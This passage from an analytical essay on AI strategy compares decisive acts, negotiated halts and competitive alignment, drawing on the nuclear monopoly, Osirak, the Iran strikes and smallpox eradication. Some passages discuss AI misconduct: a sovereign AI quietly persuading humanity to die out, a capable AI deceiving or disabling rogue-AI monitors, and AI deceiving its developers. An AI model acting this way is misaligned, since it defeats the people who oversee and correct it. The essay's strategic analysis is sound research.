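Giving every generation a veto would prevent a hasty launch and remove much of the motive for one. Nobody could launch without the newest generation's consent, so its members would no longer need to hurry to protect what they care about. But any generation could block every launch forever, and the group could no longer take power away from members whom the intelligence method had made dangerous, which was the purpose of the original rule.

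A guarantee for the losing side affects only the motive to go first. In the example where a flawed launch is worth 0, if the newest generation valued a launch on other people's terms at 90 instead of 50, the risk it would accept to go first would fall from 40 to 8 percent. The guarantee has to be part of the sovereign's design because nobody could enforce it afterwards.

Some writers propose a "last judge", an idealised person who examines what the sovereign would do and can switch it off. In the comments under his post, Cederborg describes how this could fail. In his example, a sovereign gently persuades people over a few dozen generations to let humanity die out, and nobody suffers or objects. The process that idealises the judge happens to produce a very anxious mind that is reluctant to object to anything, so the judge lets the plan go ahead. The example is contrived, but it shows that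 the value of a veto depends on the judgement and independence of whoever holds it.

All these rules restrain people who would gain by breaking them, so someone has to enforce them. In Cederborg's scenario, the limited AI counts the votes and will not launch without a majority, and it could enforce a delay or a veto in the same way. The group would then have to keep that AI running, and stop its members from altering it, for as long as any of them would gain by launching first.

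## What nuclear weapons and smallpox show about stopping a technology once

Nobody has yet carried out a decisive act against AI, so arguments about one rest mostly on models and thought experiments. The historical evidence comes from attempts to stop other dangers. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and looked for a way to avoid an arms race once the monopoly ended. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Health workers eradicated smallpox, the only one of these dangers that has not returned.

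### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Less than three months before the first atomic test, US Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned President Truman that it was "practically certain" the United States would not keep its lead indefinitely. He wrote in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) that no other country could build a bomb for some years, but that scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process. The United States could try to stop its rivals by agreement, by threat or by war.

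The United States first tried an agreement. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know more than the people it policed. Baruch (1946) argued in *The Baruch Plan* that this would simplify inspection, because anyone else who openly ran a dangerous plant would obviously be breaking the rules. The plan adapted an earlier American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspection and similar policing (quoted by HistoryCentral).

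Baruch's main addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance by the treaty, for possessing a bomb or the material for one, for seizing or obstructing the authority's plants, and for running a dangerous project without a licence. He also wanted to stop the great powers from using their UN vetoes to protect violators. He insisted on speed because a country that started from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a peaceful plant from the authority might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The authority was supposed to build such plants in several countries, so the time available to respond would have shrunk as the plan succeeded, much as it does in Gan's model of a halt.

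The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on who should go first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, but wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, quote Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, who objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. The Soviet counter-proposal, which the American ambassador Walter Bedell Smith (1946) cabled to Washington, was to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of which were American.

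Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with better diplomacy. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviet government like a threat to its existence. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

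Many American officials felt little urgency because they expected the American nuclear monopoly to last for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium it needed. He also supported publishing an official account of the project in August 1945, because he mistakenly believed it would be of little use to the Soviets. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

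Others wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that countries that favoured international control should form an alliance and threaten Russia with war unless it joined them and allowed inspections. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, he wrote that he had urged this as soon as Russia rejected Baruch's proposals. Perkins (1994) distinguishes this conditional threat from a call to attack regardless of what the Soviets did. According to the historian Gian Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread in the American military, but leaders were often cryptic about it because the country prided itself on never striking first.

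It is hard to tell whether an ultimatum would have worked. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson doubted that the bomb could be used as a direct lever even to make Russia more liberal at home, because the Russians would resent the demand too much. War would not have been quick. The historian David Holloway describes an early Cold War scenario in which the Allies would have bombed from a distance, built up Britain as a base and fought their way back into Europe, in campaigns like those of 1944 and 1945. Even if the Soviets had given in, Russell's alliance would have won the right to inspect them and would then have had to keep inspecting to enforce the terms.

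The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and, according to Holloway, twenty months later than its own target. Britain followed in 1952. The forum post *you need to know about the baruch plan* reports that the UN commission dissolved in 1952 and that a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took up part of its work in 1957.

The American nuclear monopoly shows how badly a country can misjudge its lead, but not how long the effects of a decisive act would have lasted, because the United States never carried one out. Otto Barten hopes that a harmless demonstration of superintelligence would persuade governments to stop, but the Soviet Union responded to the destruction of two cities in 1945 by accelerating its bomb project.

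An AI agreement might avoid one of the Baruch Plan's difficulties, because the United States and China both have advanced AI and neither would have to open its sites to a rival that alone held the technology. But in Gan's model, closely matched rivals have less time to respond when one of them cheats, so their agreement may be harder to keep.

### Osirak and the argument about bought time

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed a French-built research reactor near Baghdad in less than two minutes, before it had started operating. People who favour preventive strikes often cite this raid, on Osirak, as the one that worked. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects their claims. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the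 US National Security Council, argued that it delayed Saddam Hussein just long enough. Saddam had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991 and could never get one afterwards.

Pollack's argument is a coherent defence of a temporary act. The act had to buy at least as much time (B) as was needed (N), and N turned out to be about ten years. But nobody could have planned on this in 1981, since N was that short only because Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed.

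Reiter doubts that the raid gained even that much time. The reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, French technicians worked there continuously, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq cheating. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes declassified American documents suggesting that the European builders had already contained the danger.

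By Reiter's account, the programme grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned since 1979, and told him to help build a bomb in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors could then keep confirming that the reactor was in ruins while work on the bomb continued elsewhere.

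Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence Reiter considers the best, argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch to a different technical route, which it never mastered. Reiter replies that Iraq was making progress on that route, and that unsolved weapon-design problems would have delayed it in any case. In 1990 Jafar expected Iraq to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

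Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, drew on new Iraqi sources to reach a conclusion between these two. The raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but it also forced Iraq onto a harder, slower route. Although the programme was grossly inefficient, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon ten years later. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that preventive attacks can increase the danger in the long run.

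How much the raid changed depends largely on whether Iraq already had a weapons programme in 1981. Reiter thinks it did and cites an order that Saddam gave his scientists in December 1979. The account of that order comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability other insiders dispute. Saddam was certainly interested in a bomb by 1975, when he publicly called the reactor purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Paying 7,000 people to build one, as Iraq later did, was a much larger commitment, so the evidence that the raid intensified the effort is fairly strong. It is much less clear whether the raid delayed or advanced the date of an Iraqi bomb.

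The raid also made Iraq's nuclear programme harder to monitor. Before it, the most suspicious site in the country was a large building where many foreigners worked. An attack on declared AI data centres could have the same effect, especially if their owners had been allowing inspectors in.

Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief on the same research, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the result of a strike depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A country at an early stage may decide that rebuilding costs too much or struggle to find suppliers. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its elites have a greater stake in doing so. This is a hypothesis, since the brief counts only three limited attacks of this kind up to 2011, but Syria fits it. Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt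 it.

If AI follows the same pattern, a strike would work best against the developers who matter least. A country with one data centre full of imported chips might give up, but China, which has its own researchers, models and chip industry, would be much less likely to. The brief also includes the question "Strikes can buy time, but to what end?" and expresses doubt that repeated strikes are a lasting solution.

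The 1991 war and the years of inspections and sanctions that followed finally stopped Iraq's weapons programmes. That enforcement ended with the American-led invasion of 2003, which its supporters justified largely by the danger of programmes that Iraq turned out no longer to have. Uncertainty about secret programmes helped to start that war, and MIRI worries that the same uncertainty may one day lead leaders to abandon a halt.

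### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Hendrycks and Khoja, and Nate Soares of MIRI, have used American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a model for dealing with a dangerous AI project. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three uranium enrichment plants known to have been operating.

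Inspectors have since lost track of much of what remains. As of November 2026, Iran had not let the IAEA back into any of the bombed sites, and the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at an undamaged power station. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of which was close to weapons grade. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency's last estimate was 440.9 kilograms, for the day the bombing began. The agency can't establish the uranium's current amount, form or location.

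Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the IAEA admits that it doesn't know the exact location of one Iranian enrichment plant, its status or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started first. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attackers bombed.

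Pressure on Iran to open the sites has not worked so far. In June 2026 the agency's board demanded that Iran declare its uranium stocks (i24NEWS, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran declare uranium stockpiles*, 2026). In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that nothing technical prevented inspectors from returning.

This means that nobody outside Iran can estimate well how long Iran would need to build a bomb, and a government that can't estimate B can't compare it with N. It doesn't show that Iran is building one. The bombing also did not remain a single act. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that a new war began on 28 February 2026, about eight months after the first campaign ended, and that nuclear facilities were attacked again. The report doesn't establish that Iran had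 rebuilt anything by then. Seventeen months is also too short to judge the final result, since it took a decade to find out how far Iraq had got.

Iran's missing uranium is a better guide to AI than its ruined enrichment plants. Enrichment plants are large, fixed and easy to bomb, like data centres. The uranium they enrich over years is small enough to hide, like a trained model, and may survive the loss of the equipment that produced it. A model is even harder to eliminate because, unlike uranium, it can be copied as often as its holder likes.

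### Smallpox and its remaining samples

The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967. The last naturally acquired case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. A year later, an outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed one person. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

Smallpox could be eradicated because the virus spreads only between people, the rash is easy to recognise and the vaccine works well. Once vaccination had broken the last chain of infection, the virus had no animal hosts from which it could return. Countries then saved money by stopping routine vaccination. Natural smallpox therefore passes the test for an ended danger, because it would not return even if everyone stopped working to prevent it.

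The smallpox virus still exists in official stocks at two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. The World Health Organization inspects both and reviews their research. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly postponed a decision to destroy the samples. In 2014 staff found forgotten, undeclared vials of the virus in a storage room at a US government research campus in Maryland. In 2018 a Canadian-led team published the synthesis of horsepox, a related virus. Smallpox could therefore return even if the official stocks were destroyed.

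Even this success requires some upkeep, but a few inspectors, two secure laboratories and a reserve of vaccine cost far less than the surveillance in MIRI's treaty. The upkeep is small mainly because hardly anybody wants smallpox. A country that eradicated the disease benefited whether or not its neighbours did the same, and it had every reason to help them. No country fell behind by taking part, so the campaign never had to overcome competitive pressure.

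The exception was military. The Soviet Union, which had proposed global eradication in 1958 and donated a great deal of vaccine, also ran a secret programme to make smallpox into a weapon and continued it after 1980. People born after vaccination stopped have no immunity, so the campaign's success made the virus more useful as a weapon. A halt to AI could have a similar side effect, because the owner of a secret project would gain more from succeeding if everyone else had stopped.

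### Whether a stopped technology becomes harder to restart

A halt does not necessarily start to weaken as soon as it begins, because knowledge may disappear as well as spread. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapon designers and found that much of the work depended on judgement that people learned from experienced colleagues and never fully wrote down. They argued that this tacit knowledge would be lost if design work stopped for long enough and nobody trained successors. A country that wanted nuclear weapons again would then have to reinvent part of the craft, even with the documents in its archives.

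Knowledge of the American bomb project helped the Soviet Union and Britain build their own bombs, but neither could skip the work. Soviet scientists had the official American account and information from spies inside the Manhattan Project, yet they still needed an enormous programme. Zaidi and Dafoe cite one historian's estimate that it cost more than the American one. British scientists had worked on the American project themselves, but Britain still took seven years after the war to test its own bomb.

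This is a reason to expect a long halt on AI to hold somewhat better than the compute formula implies, though it probably matters little in the first decade. If 5 percent of the leading companies' roughly 5,000 technical staff left the field for good each year and nobody replaced them, about 3,000 would remain after ten years and 1,100 after thirty. They would be out of practice, but they would still outnumber the few hundred who may be critical today.

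AI developers also leave more behind than weapon designers do. The code that trained a model can train it again, and a saved model contains much of the skill that went into making it and could help with the research. Work on permitted AI would preserve related skills, as medical virology preserves the skills needed to study dangerous viruses. Uninventing AI would therefore require giving up much more than frontier research.

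Knowledge of how to manufacture advanced chips is more likely to be lost. It depends on the practical experience of engineers at a few companies, which an AI model cannot yet replace. Closing every advanced chip factory for thirty years might leave rivals with plans they could no longer carry out. A treaty that kept the factories running under inspection would preserve both the skills and the supply of chips. The loss of those skills is one of the few advantages of stopping production rather than monitoring it, but it would require thirty years without new advanced chips.

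### How AI compares

| Case | Visibility | Industry needed | Who might resume | Reward for cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Tests obvious, secret work in a closed country hard to see | Very large, run by governments | The Soviet Union, Britain and later a few others | An end to the American monopoly |
| Iraq after 1981 | Low once the work was secret | Thousands of staff and foreign suppliers | One government | A deterrent against Israel |
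| Iran since 2025 | Large plants visible, uranium stock not | Large plants, but a small stock to hide | One government | A deterrent against further attacks |
| Smallpox | Patients obvious, stored samples not | A specialised laboratory | Very few | None, except as a weapon |
| Frontier AI | Large data centres visible, small clusters and files not | Thousands of chips to train a model, few to run it | Several companies and at least two governments, more as costs fall | Profit soon, and possibly lasting dominance |

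AI has become more like nuclear technology in some ways since Zaidi and Dafoe compared them in 2021. They stressed that AI research was public, international and easier to enter than nuclear work had been in the 1940s. The leading companies now keep their strongest models in-house. Training one requires a large data centre with chips that only a few factories make, so a government searching for a frontier project has a reasonable idea of what to look for.

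The resemblance between AI and nuclear weapons may not last. Making material for a nuclear bomb still takes a large industrial effort, eighty years after the first one, which is a major reason why only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But the compute needed for a given AI system falls every year. AI also has no equivalent of a nuclear test. American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet explosion within days, while a secret training run could finish without any outward sign.

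Another difference is that AI already earns money for private companies all over the world. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes and could stop them by decree, with some military disadvantage but little economic loss. Iraq and Iran had to hide their programmes and pay for them out of public funds, whereas an AI developer can sell much of what it needs for a dangerous system as an ordinary product. A ban would therefore have to separate frontier work from a profitable industry that would have a reason to resist.

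Cheating may also bring more lasting rewards with AI than with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can survive an attack and retaliate. A rival that reaches this point can accept having fewer weapons, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union could later agree to limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such point for AI. If each improvement in AI remains worth having, a country that catches up still has reason to cut safety to get ahead, and a failed halt would not lead to anything as stable as nuclear deterrence.

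## Whether competitive alignment also only postpones the problem

Competitive alignment is the main alternative to stopping rivals. If it worked, nobody would need to guard chip factories or search for hidden data centres. But people with safe AI could still invent other technologies that might destroy civilisation, and somebody would have to keep the safe methods as good as the unsafe ones.

### Christiano's argument from later technologies

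In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano considers the objection that alignment research, including his own, seems to make no difference. AI is probably not the last technology that could cause a global catastrophe, so the world will eventually need institutions that can keep anyone from using such technologies, which he calls getting our house in order. If this happens before dangerous AI arrives, nobody will build a dangerous AI, and it won't matter whether researchers have solved alignment. If it never happens, some later technology will cause the catastrophe even if researchers have solved alignment.

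Christiano accepts that solving alignment is just "delaying the inevitable" with respect to coordination. But the world might learn to coordinate after dangerous AI becomes possible and before the next dangerous technology does. In that case, people survive the interval only if they have solved alignment.

One reader doubted that good institutions would be enough without alignment, since rules that restrain people may fail against something superhuman. Christiano replied that in a world whose institutions were fully in order, nobody would get as far as building such a system. His standard is demanding, because the institutions would have to work even if a superhuman AI would destroy the world as soon as someone built it.

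In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026), a scientist at the Astera Institute, gives reasons to expect later hazards. He argues that any deep enough understanding of nature can be used for harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and also to nuclear weapons. Experts can also miss a danger. The designers of an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954 expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not react. If superintelligence makes science ten or a hundred times as fast, science will probably uncover such dangers faster too.

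Alignment gives limited protection here, since an AI that reliably does what its users intend will also help users who intend harm. Developers can train a model to refuse, but others with the model's weights can undo that training. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which needed only a few hundred dollars to make an open language model much more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

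### A model with two hazards

Christiano expressed his argument using two probabilities in an online exchange with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk. P1 is the probability that the world coordinates before dangerous AI arrives, and P2 is the probability that it coordinates before the next hazard after that. Christiano calls the model very crude. It treats every hazard as fatal to a world that has neither coordinated nor found a technical solution, and it assumes that coordination lasts.

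If AI is the only hazard, solving alignment raises the chance of survival from P1 to 1, a gain of 1 − P1. If another hazard follows, the chance rises only to P2, so the gain is P2 − P1.

Suppose P1 is 0.2 and P2 is 0.6. Solving alignment is then worth 0.8 if nothing comes after AI and 0.4 if something does. The later hazard halves the value of the work, which is the most Christiano thinks it would do. His claim amounts to

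(P2 − P1) / (1 − P1) ≥ 1/2

The left side is the chance that a world that has failed to coordinate by the time dangerous AI arrives will coordinate before the next hazard. In the example, this chance is exactly one half.

Postponing the problem several times can add up to a good chance of solving it. If people also find a technical solution to the next hazard, they get another interval to coordinate. With an even chance of coordinating in each interval, solving alignment raises the probability of survival from 20 to 60 percent, solving the following hazard raises it to 80 percent, and solving one more raises it to 90 percent. This works only if the intervals don't get much shorter.

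The model may also be too pessimistic about later hazards, because some of them will have defences that don't depend on controlling everybody. Nielsen's example is fire. The United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety in 2014, including on safer materials and systems to detect and respond to fires, rather than trying to make matches that can't start one. That is a large permanent cost, but it doesn't require anyone to track who owns matches. If the chance of a later hazard that requires coordination were only 60 percent, solving alignment would be worth 0.56 in the example, between the 0.4 and the 0.8.

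### The same model applied to a decisive act

Christiano did not apply the model to decisive acts, as this paragraph does. Suppose an act stops all rivals for some years. If the world has not already coordinated, it has a 25 percent chance of doing so before they return. That raises the chance of coordinating before dangerous AI from 20 to 40 percent. Researchers may also use the delay to find a competitive alignment method.

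| What happens | Chance of survival if AI is the only hazard | Chance of survival if another hazard follows |
|---|---|---|
| No act, and alignment stays unsolved | 20% | 20% |
| No act, and researchers solve competitive alignment in time | 100% | 60% |
| An act, but no progress on alignment | 40% | 40% |
| An act, with a 50% chance of solving competitive alignment during the delay | 70% | 55% |
| The same act, but it leaves states too hostile to coordinate during the delay and halves their later chance | 60% | 30% |

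These inputs are guesses, but in the model an act helps only if people use the delay to coordinate or solve alignment. Otherwise their chance of survival stays at 20 percent. If there is a later hazard, an act that makes coordination less likely loses much of its value even when the alignment research succeeds. Critch's worry about hostility between developers therefore matters for later hazards as well as AI.

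An act that only burns GPUs also does nothing directly about engineered viruses or other hazards that come after AI. It may delay some of them, because scientists would have to work without more powerful AI. A singleton that controlled every dangerous technology would count as coordination in Christiano's sense and would cover later hazards too. In the model, it would then bring permanent safety, but only because lasting coordination is one of the model's assumptions.

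### Dai's objections

A 50 percent chance of later coordination seemed "really high" to Dai, who read the essay as arguing only that AI could help improve coordination as much as it could help create destructive technology. That claim about relative speeds doesn't show that coordination will probably come first. If the chance were 10 percent, solving alignment would be worth only 0.08 in the example, a tenth of its value in a world without later hazards.

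Even the claim about relative speeds may be too generous. Suppose that without advanced AI the next hazard would arrive in thirty years, and the world would have a 50 percent chance of coordinating by then. If AI makes both invention and coordination ten times as fast, the hazard arrives in three years and the chance is still 50 percent. If AI makes invention ten times as fast but coordination only twice as fast, the chance falls to 13 percent.

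Nielsen's argument supports the less favourable case, since society-wide defences tend to develop only as fast as institutions act. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) adds that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Competitive alignment could shorten the time before the next hazard, while a halt would probably lengthen it. Christiano thinks powerful AI would make coordination significantly easier, for example by helping with monitoring. Events in 2026 support Dai's view so far, since AI development sped up and the White House accord did not limit its pace.

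Dai's other objection concerns philosophical hazards, which Christiano had treated as similar to destructive technologies. For example, two AI systems might gain a great deal by merging into one with combined goals. An aligned system could merge safely only if someone had first worked out what its users value and how to preserve it, and a mistake might be permanent.

Nearly every AI, aligned or not, has a reason to help prevent a technology that would destroy everything. Dai pointed out that a philosophical problem, by contrast, may slow only the aligned systems, which have to wait while people think. Unaligned systems would have no reason to join a pact to wait, and could gain an advantage by merging or improving themselves in the meantime.

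One reply in the discussion was that unaligned systems may not have simple goals either, and might need as long as aligned systems to work out what they want. That is probably true of some, but if several unaligned systems are competing, only one needs simple goals to cause the problem. The original objection therefore shows how alignment could become a competitive disadvantage again after researchers have apparently solved it. This depends on somebody still running unaligned systems, which competitive alignment makes unnecessary but does not prevent.

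### What it takes to stay competitive

Developers may know how to align AI and still not do it. *alignment is not all you need* points out that a developer in a hurry might not implement a known solution properly. Competitive alignment removes the reason to rush or skip this work, but only while the aligned system keeps up with its competitors.

Dai doubted that aligned AI would stay competitive. A system that has to serve complicated human values will probably be more complex than one that doesn't, and therefore more expensive to design, maintain and secure. Competitors may also adopt a new algorithm that doesn't fit the existing safety method. To deal with new algorithms, Christiano plans to make one AI technique safe, then another, then the combination of the two, starting with those that developers are most likely to use. He hopes that this additional work will grow more slowly than the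 work of developing the techniques. Even if it does, the safety work continues as long as people keep inventing new techniques.

A small competitive disadvantage from alignment is tolerable if it doesn't accumulate. Christiano wants aligned AI to run factories, write software and manage armed forces about as well as unaligned AI, so that people could compete with a smaller coalition that used unaligned AI freely. Suppose the aligned side starts with 80 percent of the world's productive resources and the unaligned side with 20 percent. If alignment reduces the aligned side's output once, by a tenth, and doesn't affect growth, that side keeps an advantage of 3.6 to 1. If alignment instead reduces the aligned side's growth from 10 to 7 percent a year, the unaligned side catches up in fifty years.

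In the second case, competitive alignment would only postpone the problem, by half a century. This is a good reason to adopt Christiano's standard that alignment's share of resources should shrink towards zero. A method that slows growth by 3 percent may look nearly competitive in a one-year test.

### Many steps instead of one act

Christiano returned to decisive acts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his response to *AGI Ruin*. He considers the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because total risk can fall a great deal without any single act being pivotal. Aligned AI can help with alignment research and show convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI would be. It can also use up "free energy", the untaken opportunities that an unaligned AI might have exploited to grow explosively, such as profitable work that no AI does or computers that nobody has secured.

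People would have to keep doing all of this work. New techniques need new safety research. A demonstration that convinces one government may not convince its successor, and every new technology opens opportunities that aligned systems would have to take before unaligned ones did. But people could do most of this work without permission, and much of it would be worth doing for its direct benefits. A company that secures its computers benefits even if no other company secures its own.

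Christiano's approach also does not require one developer to acquire overwhelming power for a limited purpose. A company able to restrict everyone's computers could just as easily dictate a new world order, and states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary policy influence is more likely to work, though he admits success would be unusual by historical standards.

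### Critch's pivotal processes

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes a large change in the world from the number of people who bring it about. Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of pulse emitters, which Critch wants for emergencies, shuts down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but what Critch calls a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of it.

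Critch expects a process to be safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and because no single participant looks like a future conqueror. He asks readers to assume that the immune system would be enough, and he doesn't predict that the necessary cooperation will happen. The case for a process is therefore mainly about how to reach an outcome, with little about what would keep it in place.

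Comments on the post suggest that the software for recognising a rogue AI would need the most upkeep. A commenter with detailed knowledge of hardware attacks argued that engineers can already build computers that are practically impossible to hack, if each one has a narrow job, runs code that nobody can change, and checks its results against duplicates. An emitter might be such a computer. But another commenter replied that recognising a rogue AI is complicated. The software would have to take in a lot of outside data, and somebody would have to keep updating it, so a capable AI could probably find a way to deceive or disable it.

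Mistakes would cause damage even without an attacker. If the system watched ten million computers and wrongly flagged one in a million each day, it would destroy ten harmless machines a day. The hardware commenter also asked what an American system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. States that had installed the emitters separately would still need a common procedure for deciding when to fire them, and would need to keep trusting one another to follow it.

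### Permission at each new level

Carlsmith prefers rules that apply again at each new level of AI capability, and he thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. Under such rules, a developer that wanted to go further would submit evidence that its next system was safe, and an independent body would decide whether the developer could proceed. Researchers could meanwhile study the systems at the permitted level and use them to automate alignment research.

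This lets us compare the time gained with the time needed in stages. At each level, restraint has to last only until researchers can make the next level safe, not until they have solved alignment for every possible system, and the AI they already have may speed up that work. Rivals still limit how long each stage can last. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, an unapproved project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. A halt would probably slow that rate.

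Maintaining this arrangement takes a lot of work, because somebody has to track compute, judge the evidence at every level, and tighten the limits on compute as algorithms improve. If governments cannot verify that others have stopped research on algorithms, each may continue its own in secret. Developers also have to show secrets to the approving body, and if those leak to one of these government projects, each approval shortens the time available for the next one.

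Carlsmith would let the safety standards change if unapproved projects were catching up. This is sensible, since a strict standard is useless if a reckless project finishes first. But the approving body would then have a reason to accept more risk when a rival was close, which is the same pressure companies feel now. Carlsmith still expects a broad coalition to be able to prevent the most dangerous development for at least a few years, and he considers those first years the most valuable for research.

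### If capability jumps suddenly

All of these gradual approaches need time between one level of capability and the next. A commenter on Christiano's 2022 post found his view persuasive for a world of steady progress, but doubted that small measures would add up to enough if AI went from fairly weak to superhuman almost at once. Someone would then have to prevent the first such system or be able to counter it immediately. A developer that tests its safety methods each time capability doubles gets six tests before it builds a system a hundred times as capable, but gets none if capability increases that much in a single jump.

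Steady progress may not be enough either. Another participant in the debate pointed out that useful capabilities also have to arrive before dangerous ones. If an AI can deceive its developers before it can do good alignment research, smooth growth in both abilities does little to help them.

Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's confidence in sharp jumps is unjustified. He expects AI to get gradually better at improving AI, and thinks that by the time it can double the pace of AI research, it will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. METR's estimate that AI assistance has sped up Anthropic's development fits his expectation of gradual improvement, but it doesn't show that alignment research has sped up as much.

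Sudden jumps strengthen the case for a decisive act only if the careful developer jumps first and has already aligned the system. If a careless rival jumps first, nobody has time to stop it. A halt has some advantage here because it prevents the large training runs in which many jumps might occur, but a sufficiently good new algorithm could still make a small hidden cluster dangerous.

### What each approach has to keep up

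| Approach | What someone has to achieve once | What someone has to keep doing | What happens if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive act | Enough power to stop every rival, and a successful operation | Find hidden chips and models, control new production and research, prevent conflict within the group in charge | Rivals rebuild, probably needing fewer chips than before |
| Negotiated halt | Agreement between the leading powers and a register of chips | Inspect sites, detect violations within the response window, keep every important member willing | Members race again, possibly with more compute |
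| Competitive alignment | A safe method that costs almost nothing and works on the strongest systems | Extend the method to new techniques, prevent misuse, prepare for later hazards | Unsafe systems gain an advantage as soon as a new technique works better without the method |

Competitive alignment is the only one of these approaches that developers would mostly want to maintain anyway. A company forced to leave its chips idle has a reason to evade the inspectors, which gets stronger as its prospects improve, but it has no reason to evade a safe method that puts it at no disadvantage. It may even pay to improve the method, because customers prefer systems that do what they ask. These incentives don't extend to preventing misuse or later hazards, where the company that pays for protection may get little of the benefit.

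Competitive alignment has less margin for error, however, because every developer is already at the frontier when it fails, whereas a developer who violates a halt usually needs months or years to reach a dangerous system. Suppose A and B both use a safe method that takes no extra time, and someone discovers a much better technique that needs another six months of safety work. This immediately returns them to their original race, in which A expects 70 by skipping the work and 50 if both do it.

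They would then need some way to stop for six months. Carlsmith argues for "building the brakes", which means preparing the ability to restrain AI development before anyone knows whether restraint will be necessary. For competitive alignment, this would mean keeping chip registers and trained inspectors ready through years when nobody had a reason to cheat. Governments might find it hard to justify the expense, but they would have little time to set up registers or train inspectors after the new technique appeared.
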